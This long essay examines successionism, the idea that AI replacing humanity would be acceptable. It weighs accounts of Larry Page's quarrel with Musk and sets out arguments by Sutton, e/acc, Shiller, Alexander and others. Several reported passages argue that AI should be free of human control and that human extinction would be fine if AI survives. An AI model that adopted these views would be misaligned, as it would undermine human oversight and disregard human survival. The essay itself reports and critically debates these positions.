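# Larry Page as the standard example of accepting AI as humanity's successor

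## What Page is reported to have said, and who reported it

Larry Page is an American computer scientist who founded Google with Sergey Brin in 1998 and was its chief executive in the summer of 2015. People who write about the risks of AI also know him for a late-night argument with Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Page reportedly told Musk that digital life is the next step in evolution, and called him a "speciesist" for putting human beings first. Writers on AI now use the exchange as their standard example of successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place, even if humans die out. As far as anyone has shown, Page has not set out such a view in public, and the evidence that he holds it comes from other people's reports of what he said in private.

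A speciesist gives a being more or less moral weight merely because of its species. The word comes from arguments about the treatment of animals, and Page reportedly extended it to machines. If a mind's substrate (the material it runs on, such as brain tissue or silicon chips) has no moral importance in itself, then preferring a human to an otherwise identical digital mind looks like the same sort of prejudice. Musk's side of the argument was closer to what researchers call alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals and conduct fit what people intend or value. He wanted to know what would stop powerful machines from eliminating people.

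### The accounts, from 2015 to 2026

The disagreement seems to be older than the party that made it famous. Musk often slept at Page's house in Palo Alto when he was in Silicon Valley, and the two talked about AI late into the night. Thier (2023), in *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI*, quotes the journalist Ashlee Vance, who published a biography of Musk in May 2015, on Musk's growing fear that Page, out of naivety, "may very well be working on the end of mankind". In this early account, Musk fears that Page will cause a disaster through carelessness, and there is no hint that Page would welcome it.

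The physicist Max Tegmark, a guest at the party, gave the first detailed account of it in *Life 3.0* (2017). He dates the argument to 18 July 2015 in Napa Valley, California, where Musk and his then wife, Talulah Riley, were hosting. Tegmark and his wife had dinner with Page and his wife, and they discussed whether machines would necessarily be conscious, a question Page dismissed as a red herring. Page and Musk began their debate later, after cocktails, and continued into the early hours as more bystanders gathered around them.

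Tegmark calls Page's position digital utopianism and sums it up as the view that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step in the cosmic evolution". In this view, if people let digital minds be free and do not try to stop or enslave them, "the outcome is almost certain to be good". Page also argued that life should spread through the Galaxy and beyond, and that it could only do so in digital form. He feared that "AI paranoia" would delay all this or lead to a military takeover of AI. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything people care about, but Tegmark records no answer. At times Page accused Musk of being "specieist".

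Six years later, *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract adapted from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, dated the exchange differently, to Musk's 2013 birthday party, also in Napa Valley. In Isaacson's account, Musk argued that AI systems might replace humans unless people built in safeguards. Page asked why it would matter if machines someday surpassed humans in intelligence, or even consciousness, since that would just be the next stage of evolution. Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe. Page asked why machine consciousness would be worth any less, and called Musk a "specist". Musk answered, "Well, yes, I am pro-human."

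That December, four New York Times reporters published their own account of the quarrel, *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), drawing on interviews with more than 80 people, two of whom had been at the party. They put the quarrel in July 2015, on the first night of a three-day celebration of Musk's 44th birthday. Page has a vocal cord ailment and spoke in a whisper, so some of the more than 30 guests moved closer to hear. They report Page saying that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Tegmark mentions neither idea. Page then called Musk a "specieist", an insult Musk later described as "the last straw".

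Musk gave his version under oath on 28 April 2026, as the first witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he had helped to found in 2015 and left in 2018. The Ringer (2026), which had a reporter in the courtroom, places the conversation at Page's home. Musk testified that he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all the humans, and that Page said "that will be fine as long as AI survives." Musk called this insane and said Page had called him a "species-ist" for being pro-human. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) quotes the testimony with a few words changed but the same substance, so there is little doubt about what Musk told the jury.

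| Account | Time and place | Others present | Words quoted from Page | What Page accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | 18 July 2015, party in Napa Valley | Tegmark and a growing circle of guests | "specieist" | Free digital minds as a desirable next step, with a good outcome almost certain |
| Isaacson | 2013, birthday party in Napa Valley | Not stated | "specist" | Machines surpassing humans as the next stage of evolution |
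| Metz and colleagues | July 2015, birthday party in Napa Valley | Some of more than 30 guests | "specieist" | Merger with machines, and a competition that the best intelligence wins |
| Musk's testimony, in The Ringer | Page's home, no date | Nobody named | "fine as long as AI survives"; "species-ist" | The death of all humans, if AI survives |

### 2013 or 2015

Isaacson's year is probably wrong. Tegmark gives a specific day, the Times reporters identify the occasion by Musk's age, and Gary Rivlin's *AI Valley* (2025) also has the two men quarrelling bitterly about AI in the summer of 2015. They argued so often that they may have had the same row at two birthday parties in the same valley, but a mistake by Isaacson seems likelier, because his chronology is also loose elsewhere in that part of the book. He places the only meeting of a safety council for DeepMind, the London AI laboratory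 that Google had bought, before a talk Musk had with President Obama in May 2015. Metz and colleagues date what is evidently the same meeting, held at SpaceX, to 14 August 2015.

Isaacson uses the party to explain why Musk tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind at the end of 2013, when Musk told DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". If the party took place in July 2015, Musk's distrust must have come from something earlier, presumably those late-night talks in Palo Alto. The later date does fit Musk's claim in court, quoted by Dawn, that "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist.'" He dined with Sam Altman, his future co-founder, only a few weeks after the party. But Musk had tried to keep DeepMind out of Page's hands more than a year before, so he probably would have wanted a rival laboratory even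 without the insult.

There is a smaller discrepancy about how the friendship ended. The Times reporters write that the two stopped speaking soon after the party. Musk said in court and to Isaacson that Page broke with him because Musk had hired Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's best AI scientists, away for OpenAI. If that is right, the friendship ended over the hiring, and their philosophical disagreement was at most a contributing factor.

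### Whether Page accepted human extinction

The difference between Tegmark's report and Musk's testimony is much more serious than the difference between the dates. In Tegmark's report, Page thinks digital life is desirable and expects things to go well, while in Musk's testimony he would find it fine if every human died, provided that AI survived. Page could hold both opinions, since he might be nearly certain of a good outcome and also indifferent to the remaining risk. But someone can expect a good outcome without being indifferent, and successionism in the full sense requires something like that indifference, because it is a view about what would be acceptable if humans did die out.

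Tegmark does not quite say whom the outcome was supposed to be good for. In his diagram of the camps in the AI debate, he puts the digital utopians among those who think human-level AI is virtually guaranteed to be good for humanity. On that reading, Page expected people to do well along with the machines. But Tegmark's sentence about Page himself is vaguer, and Musk would hardly have kept returning to the same question if Page's answer had reassured him.

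The two 2023 accounts fall somewhere in between. In Isaacson's, Page asks why it would matter if machines surpassed humans. Surpassing people doesn't mean killing them, but Musk had just raised extinction, and the question reads naturally as a reply to that. In the Times version, humans merge with their machines, which arguably changes the species rather than ending it. The contest for resources sounds harsher, but Metz and colleagues do not report whether Page thought the losers would survive.

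The accounts also differ about consciousness, which could change the ethics of Page's position. In Isaacson's account, Page argues that if a machine can be conscious, its consciousness is just as valuable as a human's. That argument gives no reason to value an unconscious machine. In Tegmark's account, Page calls the issue a red herring. He may have meant that machine minds would obviously be conscious, or that it makes no difference whether they are. Someone who meant the latter could be content with a universe in which nobody feels anything. Tegmark's one clause on the dinner conversation doesn't show which Page meant. Musk's sworn version includes only "AI survives", with no condition about what the AI is like.

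Every account reports the same insult, apart from its spelling, but they differ on why Page used it. Tegmark explains it as a complaint that Musk treated some life forms as inferior just because they were made of silicon and not carbon. Someone could make that complaint and still want humans to have a long future. By the time of the trial, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was reporting that Page had used the word because Musk put the survival of humanity above that of AI. This later explanation, which goes back to Musk, makes Page sound much more alarming.

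People also attribute other phrases to Page without any sign that he said them. Isaacson writes that Page considered Musk's speech about the flicker of consciousness "sentimental nonsense", but the words are Isaacson's. He doesn't put them in quotation marks, and "considered" describes a thought rather than speech. The only word he quotes from Page in the whole scene is "specist", while he quotes Musk in complete sentences. Anyone who quotes "sentimental nonsense" as Page's reply is quoting Isaacson's summary.

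A better-documented case of Page's view becoming harsher in retelling is an October 2025 Wall Street Journal essay on AI leaders. In the excerpts that appear in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, the essayist cites *Life 3.0* for Page's view and sums it up as "Leave them off the leash and let the best minds win". Tegmark wrote of letting digital minds be free, but his passage doesn't mention a leash or winners. The idea that the best would win is in the Times article. The excerpt also omits the prediction that the result would be good. A reader who knew only the excerpt would think Page wants a fight and does not mind who loses, which differs from Tegmark's account. Slashdot's summary also misdates the conversation to 2017, the year the book came out.

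### The witnesses and the trial

Tegmark had a side in this argument. In 2014 he had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that set out to make AI safety research respectable, and Musk had attended its conference in Puerto Rico six months before the party. Tegmark's account, written two years after the party, is a summary with a single quoted word. Its tone counts in its favor, because advocates who misremember their opponents tend to make them sound worse than Page does here. Tegmark calls Page thoughtful and eloquent, gives reasons for Page's views, and records worries of Page's that a hostile witness would have left out.

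The Times article is weaker corroboration than the number of interviews suggests. Metz and colleagues do not name the two partygoers they spoke to, or say which details came from them. They use Tegmark's unusual spelling, "specieist", and speak of Page's "digital utopia", so part of the account may well come from Tegmark or his book. All the guests were family or friends of the host, and Tegmark says Page seemed outnumbered. They were listening to Page whisper, late at night, after drinks. People can be trusted to remember the drift of an argument and one striking insult under such conditions, but perhaps not much else.

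Isaacson names no source for the scene, but he had long access to Musk, and the lines he quotes in full are Musk's.

Musk himself had the most to gain from the story. He accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission and, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026), wanted more than $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and its investor Microsoft. He also owned a competing company, xAI. The Page story helped his case because it explained why OpenAI had to be an open-source nonprofit, which he called the opposite of Google. *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* notes that this was the first time he had told the story under oath, and that everything he said that day was in service of a lawsuit. The oath gave him a stronger reason not to lie, but it could not make an eleven-year-old memory more accurate.

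Tegmark published the insult seven years before Musk filed the suit in 2024, so Musk did not invent the quarrel for the jury. The sentence about extinction lacks that earlier support. Thier quotes interviews from 2023 in which Musk complained that Page was "quite cavalier" about the danger of AI and wanted a "digital god" as soon as possible. Musk allowed that it was "at least my perception" that Page took safety too lightly. This complaint describes someone who thinks the disaster will not happen, whereas in the testimony Page is told to suppose that it does and is content.

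The setting makes this harder to check. Roytburg, covering the same testimony, places the exchange at a 2015 meeting where Page predicted that AI would bring utopia, while The Ringer places it at Page's house. If Musk was recalling one of their private talks in Palo Alto, only he and Page could know what was said, and the guests in Napa Valley cannot confirm it. He may also have merged several conversations, as people do with old arguments they have retold many times. The Ringer's reporter found his account so muddled that she doubted she would have followed it without already knowing the story.

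OpenAI's lawyers apparently did not challenge Musk's story about Page. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* mentions no challenge to it in its account of the cross-examination. According to that account, OpenAI's lead counsel, William Savitt, did not attack Musk's fears about AI but argued that Musk had been at least as interested in the profits as anyone at OpenAI. The defence had little reason to protect a Google founder's reputation, and Fortune (2026) reported that the judge had told both sides to keep the dangers of AI to humanity out of the trial. Savitt did challenge Musk's recollection of a meeting with Obama, asking whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed that it was about AI safety. The same question is worth asking about the Page story, because other people have vouched for the argument and the insult, but only Musk has vouched for "fine as long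 as AI survives".

Page could have contradicted Musk, but it is unclear whether anyone called Page to testify. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), published two weeks after Musk testified, does not name Page among the witnesses. It lists Musk, Sutskever, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chair Bret Taylor "and others".

### Page's own words and his silence

Page's most relevant public remark suggests, if anything, that he wanted humanity to survive. In 2014, he told the broadcaster Charlie Rose at a TED event that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity. "He wants to go to Mars, to back up humanity," Page explained, and he called that "a worthy goal", as Thier recounts. Someone who did not care whether humans survived would have no obvious reason to praise that goal. But this is weak evidence, because Page was making a point about companies as a form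 of philanthropy, he was talking about a close friend, and he said it a year before the party. He could also have thought humanity worth backing up only until something better came along.

Page has neither confirmed nor corrected the story since. He did not answer The Wall Street Journal in 2025, and he had made no comment when Musk repeated the charge in court. His silence is weak evidence that the story is accurate, even though the charge is ugly and a denial would be easy. He hardly ever gives interviews about anything, so he would probably have stayed silent whether the story was accurate, exaggerated or false.

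Other people continue to report what Page has said. Musk told the story again on a Tablet magazine podcast on 1 December 2026, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). A few weeks earlier, another podcast host, Patrick O'Shaughnessy, relayed an anecdote in which someone asks Page what share of the world's computing will end up in space and Page replies "five nines", meaning 99.999%. Musk endorsed it on X as one of Page's many accurate predictions. In *Musk Backs Secondhand Page Claim as Google Tests Orbital AI* (2026), EconoTimes could find no statement from Page himself and could not establish his exact words, what he meant by computing, or when he thought it would happen.

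## Why writers group Page with Richard Sutton and the effective accelerationists

Because Page has stayed silent, writers on successionism have a good anecdote about him but almost nothing to quote. Journalists tend to tell the anecdote first and then turn to people who defend succession in public. One is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. Journalists also regularly turn to the effective accelerationists, or e/acc, a movement that began online in 2022 and whose members want AI to advance as fast as possible because they think this follows the direction of the universe.

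### The pairing in print

Lovely's (2024) *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin, begins with Page, who "thinks superintelligent AI is 'just the next step in evolution'" and has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". Sutton appears in the next paragraph and e/acc later. Lovely applies "reportedly" only to the second claim about Page, although the first also rests on other people's reports. Lovely also slightly exaggerates the insult, because calling Musk a speciesist is not quite the same as condemning all work against extinction, and "sentimental nonsense" is Isaacson's phrase.

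Lovely put both men's views to Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, who said they were "playing dice with humanity's future" and that this should be a crime. When Lovely asked what he would outlaw, Bengio named building AI systems that could overpower people and "have their own self-interest by design". Sutton has argued in public for AI that sets its own goals. If Tegmark heard Page correctly, Page wanted people to leave digital minds free, which comes close. But Bengio was relying on hearsay about Page, whereas he could judge Sutton by Sutton's own words.

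David A. Price used the same order in his October 2025 Wall Street Journal essay on AI's "Cheerful Apocalyptics", which described Page as wanting to "let the best minds win". Price went from the party to an interview with Sutton. Sigal Samuel also mentions Page early in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), before reporting from a symposium on the "worthy successor", an idea from the AI commentator Daniel Faggella. The blogger Scott Alexander opened *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) with two Business Insider stories, one about Page's insult and one headlined "Effective Accelerationists Don't Care If Humans Are Replaced By AI".

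It is much harder to establish how many people in AI hold the view. Lovely cites a 2022 survey in which nearly half of machine learning researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The survey measured what researchers expect, and someone who expects a disaster may still be appalled by it. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, told Price that such talk is common when AI researchers meet over dinner or at parties, and that the real believers are few but hold influential positions. Lanier is well placed to hear these conversations, but this is one critic's impression, and people don't always mean what they say at parties.

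Samuel writes as if the successionists could win, and her subtitle calls for a new humanism before they do. The symposium she describes shows that the idea has an organized following, but not what share of AI researchers agree with it, since people who attend such an event are presumably drawn to the idea.

### Sutton's case for succession

In a 2015 talk, Lovely reports, Sutton asked his audience to suppose that "everything fails" and AI kills everyone, then asked whether it was "so bad that humans are not the final form" of intelligent life. In 2023 he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession".

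He explained why at more length in a podcast interview in September 2025, which the host published as Patel, in *Richard Sutton*. Sutton gave Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a unified point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
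4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps. The first describes the present, though, and the argument needs it to hold in the future too. It depends mostly on the fourth. Sutton had discussed something like that step with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, at a 2023 conference session in Toronto. According to Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Agüera y Arcas said history has almost no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, and Sutton agreed. Bengio, however, points out that humans have driven hundreds of other species extinct, mostly by accident. Both claims could be true if exterminating has to be deliberate, but an accident could also wipe out humanity.

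Even if all four steps hold, they do not imply extinction. Sutton's conclusion is that power will pass to AI "or to AI-enabled, augmented humans", and he told Patel that some of the possible outcomes would be bad. So he needs a separate argument for welcoming the change, which he bases on cosmic history. He divides the universe's history into four stages: dust became stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed entities. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. People can have intelligent children, for example, without knowing what intelligence is. The makers of a designed mind understand it, so they can change it in ways and at speeds that replication doesn't allow, and the mind can then design others. Sutton thinks people should be proud of starting this age of design.

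Today's AI doesn't fit this history well. Lovely notes that nobody really understands how deep learning systems work, and that developers train them on data instead of building them from well-understood principles. Connor Leahy, an AI developer, told him that it is "more like we're poking something in a Petri dish". By Sutton's own definition, that sounds closer to the age of replication. Sutton could answer that his second step covers this, since researchers will eventually understand intelligence, but he would then have to hope that they do so before AI succeeds humanity.

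Sutton also compares AIs to children. He told Patel that people can choose to regard AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to say "they're not us" and be horrified. Patel replied that kinship is a weak reason to welcome a successor, because Nazis were human too and nobody would happily hand power to a generation of them. He wanted developers to give AIs good values, much as parents do for their children without planning their whole lives. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone could agree on. Patel thought not, but said people still teach their children to be honest. Sutton largely agreed, and added that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

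That is a real restriction, and accounts that portray Sutton as happy to see humanity exterminated tend to omit it. But it is hard to reconcile with the rest of what he says. If succession is inevitable, it will happen whether or not people volunteer, and he also warned Patel against humans feeling "entitlement" because they happened to be here first.

Sutton's answers about extinction do not quite match either. He told Lovely that "Biological extinction, that's not the point", since human understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". When Price asked him directly about AIs wiping out humanity, he said that he saw nothing sacred in human DNA, and that it would be all right if people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. Conscious AIs that killed a harmless humanity would meet the condition he gave Lovely, that something of the human mind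 carries on, but not the one he gave Price, that humans are holding the universe back.

Sutton is more consistent about control. His talk abstract, *The future of AI*, rejects "centralized control based on fear/safety" and calls for decentralized cooperation, for both AI and people. In Toronto he called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. Rifat records an exception for systems such as self-driving cars, so Sutton does not want every machine to choose its own purposes, but he thinks some future AIs should be more like citizens than tools.

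### Thermodynamics and e/acc

The founders of e/acc reach a similar place from physics. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, wrote under the name Beff Jezos until Forbes identified him in December 2023. Fridman, in *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, then introduced him as the man behind the account. He had set out the movement's principles with another pseudonymous writer, bayeslord, the year before. Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, start from the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation, on which matter that receives a steady flow of energy tends to rearrange itself so as to capture more of it. They derive this from a theorem that compares the probability of a process with the probability of its exact reverse:

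P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(ΔS / k)

Here ΔS is the entropy (roughly, disorder) that the process produces and k is a constant. The more entropy a process produces, the less likely it is to run backwards. Jezos and bayeslord conclude from this that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at capturing free energy (energy that can do work) and turning it into entropy. Their conclusion goes well beyond the equation, which compares a process only with its own reversal and does not rank possible futures.

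They extend the principle by analogy, treating evolution as a special case of it, intelligence as a faster form of evolution, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources to whatever helps civilization grow. They then borrow the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness improves at a rate proportional to how much fitness varies within it. They argue that regulation slows adaptation by reducing variety, and that it is better to let markets determine what a new technology is good for.

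Writers on successionism quote the sentence near the end of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that says e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Verdon counts himself among the movement's "post-humanists", who think that intelligence will have to move into non-biological material to spread to the stars. Someone who wants to upload their own mind to a computer could agree with all of this. A person with no allegiance to biology can still want people to survive in some form, or even as they are.

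People disagree about whether Verdon accepts human extinction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is certain that he does. In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* (2023), Mowshowitz writes that Verdon supports actions that Verdon himself thinks are likely to kill everyone, and that Verdon believes this would be good. He cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the idea that AI could kill everyone, who thought he and Verdon agreed about what would happen and disagreed only about whether it would be terrible.

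Several of Mowshowitz's readers objected. One passed on a friend's claim that Verdon has said he doesn't expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. The friend called e/acc an "alignment by default" philosophy whose followers trust markets to keep AI and humans on good terms, since killing off the humans would be a loss. On this account, Verdon would be glad for AI to survive if an asteroid killed all humans, a much milder view than Mowshowitz attributes to him. Another reader quoted the 2022 tenets to show that Verdon does care about consciousness. In the tenets, Jezos and bayeslord say nobody need worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligences, but only because they think conscious ones would outcompete them. A third reader reasonably asked for evidence of that, since an AI that felt nothing might compete perfectly well.

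Even Mowshowitz says that only a small minority of effective accelerationists, perhaps 15 percent of those who put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles, endorse the position he ascribes to Verdon. Marc Andreessen, the billionaire investor whom Lovely calls perhaps the movement's most famous proponent, argues that slowing AI down "will cost lives". His argument is based on preventing human deaths.

### From a trend to a duty

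Samuel and the philosopher Shannon Vallor object that even if cosmic history has a direction, nobody has a duty to help it along. Lovely makes much the same complaint when he lists the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is natural is good, among the ingredients of e/acc. A reader commenting on the 2022 tenets made the point more bluntly with the example of a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should return its nutrients to the soil. Even if the doctor is right about what happens to her body, he is wrong not to treat her.

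The objection seems to me decisive against e/acc's argument as Verdon and bayeslord wrote it.

The effective accelerationists' argument begins with a universe that favors turning free energy into entropy and ends with civilizations that turn that energy into "utility". A forest fire also produces a lot of entropy, so ranking a civilization above a fire requires the further premise that intelligence or growth is good. Anyone who already accepts that premise doesn't need the thermodynamics.

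Sutton's position is less clear. His abstract calls AI the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case" people should welcome it bravely and proudly. Samuel and Vallor reject this inference from what is inevitable to what people should welcome. Sutton was more careful with Patel. He said he was trying to be realistic and to ask "how we should feel about it", and he described the pride as a choice. This partly answers Samuel and Vallor, because nobody has to derive a choice from cosmology. He also has reasons that do not depend on any trend, such as the wrong of enslaving intelligent beings and humanity's poor record so far. Patel replied to the point about humanity's record that Russians in the 1900s also had good reason to want change, but should still have asked what kind before supporting the Bolshevik Revolution.

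### Faggella's conditions

Faggella makes that question the center of his view. He defines a worthy successor as an AI so capable and valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future. An AI would not qualify just by defeating humanity. Sutton was the second guest in Faggella's interview series on the subject. The August 2024 episode, The Trajectory's *Richard Sutton* (2024), is subtitled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". It makes sense to group the two men, but Faggella's test gives people a reason to hold back an AI that fails it, and so to want much of the control that Sutton distrusts.

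### How closely Page fits

| | On the record? | Forecast or endorsement? | Controlling AI | If humans die out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page | No, only in others' reports | Both, according to Tegmark | Leave digital minds free, according to Tegmark | "Fine as long as AI survives", according to Musk alone |
| Sutton | Yes, since at least 2015 | Both | No centralized control; change should be voluntary | Acceptable on conditions, which vary between interviews |
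| Verdon, for e/acc | Yes, since 2022, at first under a pseudonym | Both | Leave it to markets and competition | Good, according to Mowshowitz; defenders say he does not expect it |
| Faggella | Yes | Endorsement, on conditions | Avoid building an unworthy successor | Depends on whether the successor is worthy |

The grouping works best for Page as Tegmark describes him. In that account, Page's cosmic case for digital life is very nearly Sutton's, and seven years after the party Verdon and bayeslord made almost the same point about spreading through space. All of them also regard fear of AI as an obstacle. If Page said what Tegmark remembers, writers are right to see a resemblance.

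The grouping explains less well why Page held these views. No account of the party has him appeal to thermodynamics or the wisdom of markets, as the effective accelerationists do. He comes closest in the Times account, where he predicts a contest between intelligences but gives no reason to welcome the result. Nobody reports him arguing, as Sutton does, that succession is inevitable because the world has no common government, or comparing AI to children.

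Grouping Page with Sutton and the effective accelerationists harms him most on the question in the table's last column. A reader who has just heard Sutton say that biological extinction is not the point will probably assume that Page agrees, though the only direct evidence for that is Musk's testimony. That reader is unlikely to assume that Page also shares Sutton's qualifications, such as his statement to Patel that change should be voluntary. Nobody has reported whether Page would agree with that.

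## Arguments against and for the view ascribed to Page

The word "speciesist" implies an argument, although no witness reports Page setting it out step by step:

1. How much a being matters morally depends on what its mind is like, for example on whether it can suffer, enjoy things and make plans. Its species and its substrate make no difference in themselves.
2. A digital mind could be like a human mind in all those respects.
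3. A digital mind could therefore matter as much as a human one, and anyone who still preferred the human merely for being human would be prejudiced.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, starts from a similar premise in *A reflection on the posts I have written*. He thinks future AI systems are quite likely to be moral patients (beings whose interests count morally), and that people should not discriminate against them on arbitrary grounds. In *The standard case for delaying AI*, he makes that charge against effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) who want to slow AI down. They say they care impartially about everyone's well-being, but he thinks their case depends on an unstated preference for the human species.

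Many people who fear AI can accept all three steps, though. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky and those who share his fears are generally happy to care about the welfare of digital minds, and don't mind that such minds would run on silicon. He writes in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* that "not all fear is hatred". Someone can agree with Page about how much digital minds would matter and still agree with Musk about the danger.

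### From equal standing to replacement

Even if digital minds have the same moral standing as people, that does not make it acceptable for them to replace people. Two neighbors matter equally, but neither may kill the other to get his house. If it is wrong to kill a mind because of what it is made of, that protects people as well as digital minds. A successionist therefore needs another premise, usually that the amount of good in the world matters and not who enjoys it.

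Peter Singer, the philosopher who made the word "speciesism" famous, writes that the replacement of our species by other conscious intelligent life "is not in itself, impartially considered, catastrophic". He compares it to the rise of human intelligence, which was bad for chimpanzees, good for humans, and of debatable value "from the point of view of the universe". His claim covers only conscious successors, and "not catastrophic" is much weaker than "desirable".

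The philosopher Derek Shiller goes further in his paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), which begins with a case like climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to go on warming the planet for a small gain to people alive now. But doing so also affects who will be born, so the people who suffer from it would not otherwise have existed and are not made worse off by it. The wrong must therefore lie in choosing a worse-off population over a better-off one. Shiller argues that if people should not choose the worse-off population for a small gain, they should also accept a small loss to choose the better-off one.

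He then assumes that people will be able to make artificial minds with every morally relevant quality of human ones, including consciousness, and that designers could fairly easily leave out human failings such as cruelty, aging and desires that nobody could satisfy. Land, energy and materials are limited, so he concludes that people should eventually arrange their own extinction and leave the resources to beings who would live better. He rules out force and suicide, and would not forbid anyone to have children. Each human generation might be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company.

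Some readers will think it better to improve humans than replace them. Shiller replies that evolution did not make our bodies easy to fix, and that even perfected humans would need a great deal of food and space. Others value humanity as part of the world's diversity, as they value gorillas and whales. He answers that artificial creatures could be far more varied than people are, and that a token number of humans could live on in small communities. Still others may think that struggle gives life meaning, and he responds that designers could include exactly as much struggle as is good for the creatures.

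Shiller argues carefully, but he assumes that digital minds would turn out well, which is what Musk wanted Page to explain. He acknowledges how much this assumption matters and says that readers may treat his argument as a reductio, in which an unacceptable conclusion shows that one of the assumptions must be false.

### Alexander's two futures

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander writes that he had thought the difference in values between Page and Musk was unbridgeable, but found he could imagine futures in which he would side with either man.

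In Alexander's optimistic story, AIs are like smarter humans, with hopes and dreams that people would recognize. They live peacefully with humans for a while, then settle the galaxy along with some cyborgs. Humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they prefer sexbots to real relationships. The AIs remember them fondly and make art that people could no more understand than a caveman could understand *Ulysses*. In the pessimistic story, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and converts the galaxy into paperclips. It feels nothing, makes no art, and destroys every record of human history for its atoms. He expects something in between by default, and whether he would call it a catastrophe depends on the details.

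Consciousness matters most to him. Any information processing advanced enough to outcompete people may be conscious, or only a few kinds of mind may be, in which case the universe could lose consciousness forever. He would also accept successors more readily if they were distinct individuals. Millions of copies of a model such as GPT can run at once, but they might work together more like a hive mind than a nation. Even the paperclip AI would be curious about physics, since that would help it make better paperclips, but it would not care about philosophy. Music may be an accident of the human brain's design, and an AI optimized for only one goal might have none.

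In the Times account, Page expected humans to merge with machines, which would make the choice between them less stark. Alexander thinks this will not happen by default. Surgeons could already implant swords and guns in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. The chess example is good evidence that merging would not help people win Page's contest between intelligences, but weaker evidence that people would not merge for other reasons, such as living longer.

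Even if the AIs passed all these tests, Alexander would still feel some resistance. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than people and presumably just as conscious. He asks whether humans should stop them if some clever trick would work, and bets that "even Larry Page would support Team Human". He doubts that this is speciesism, since it would be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. The aliens would be violating basic rights to life, liberty and property, and he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not use force.

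This is a strong objection to "fine as long as AI survives", if Page said that about machines that had killed everyone. It does not apply to Shiller, who also rules out force.

Robin Hanson, an economist who was an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, thinks it is a mistake to compare AIs to aliens. He argues in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that AIs will be "literally our descendants". He counts as "genes" whatever parts of us shape our descendants' behavior, and says that for at least ten thousand years most human genes in this sense have been cultural. He says people are now giving AIs a taste for laughter, friendship, law and liberty, which the AIs will tend to pass on to the AIs they build. Hanson imagines someone who wants to keep everyone on Earth because people in space would one day outnumber those at home and might kill them. He considers this an obvious error, because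 the people in space would also be descendants of people on Earth, and there is no general reason to be hostile to one kind of descendant before any exist.

Hanson has a good reply to people who fear AIs only because they are strange and powerful. But Alexander objected to AIs killing humans, and humans may resist that just as a mother may defend herself against a son who plans to murder her. A commenter on *2012 Robin Hanson comment on Intelligence Explosion* noted that descendants have not typically had both the power and the desire to exterminate their ancestors. The commenter added that if Hanson believes AIs will have values close to ours, he disagrees with his opponents about facts, not philosophy.

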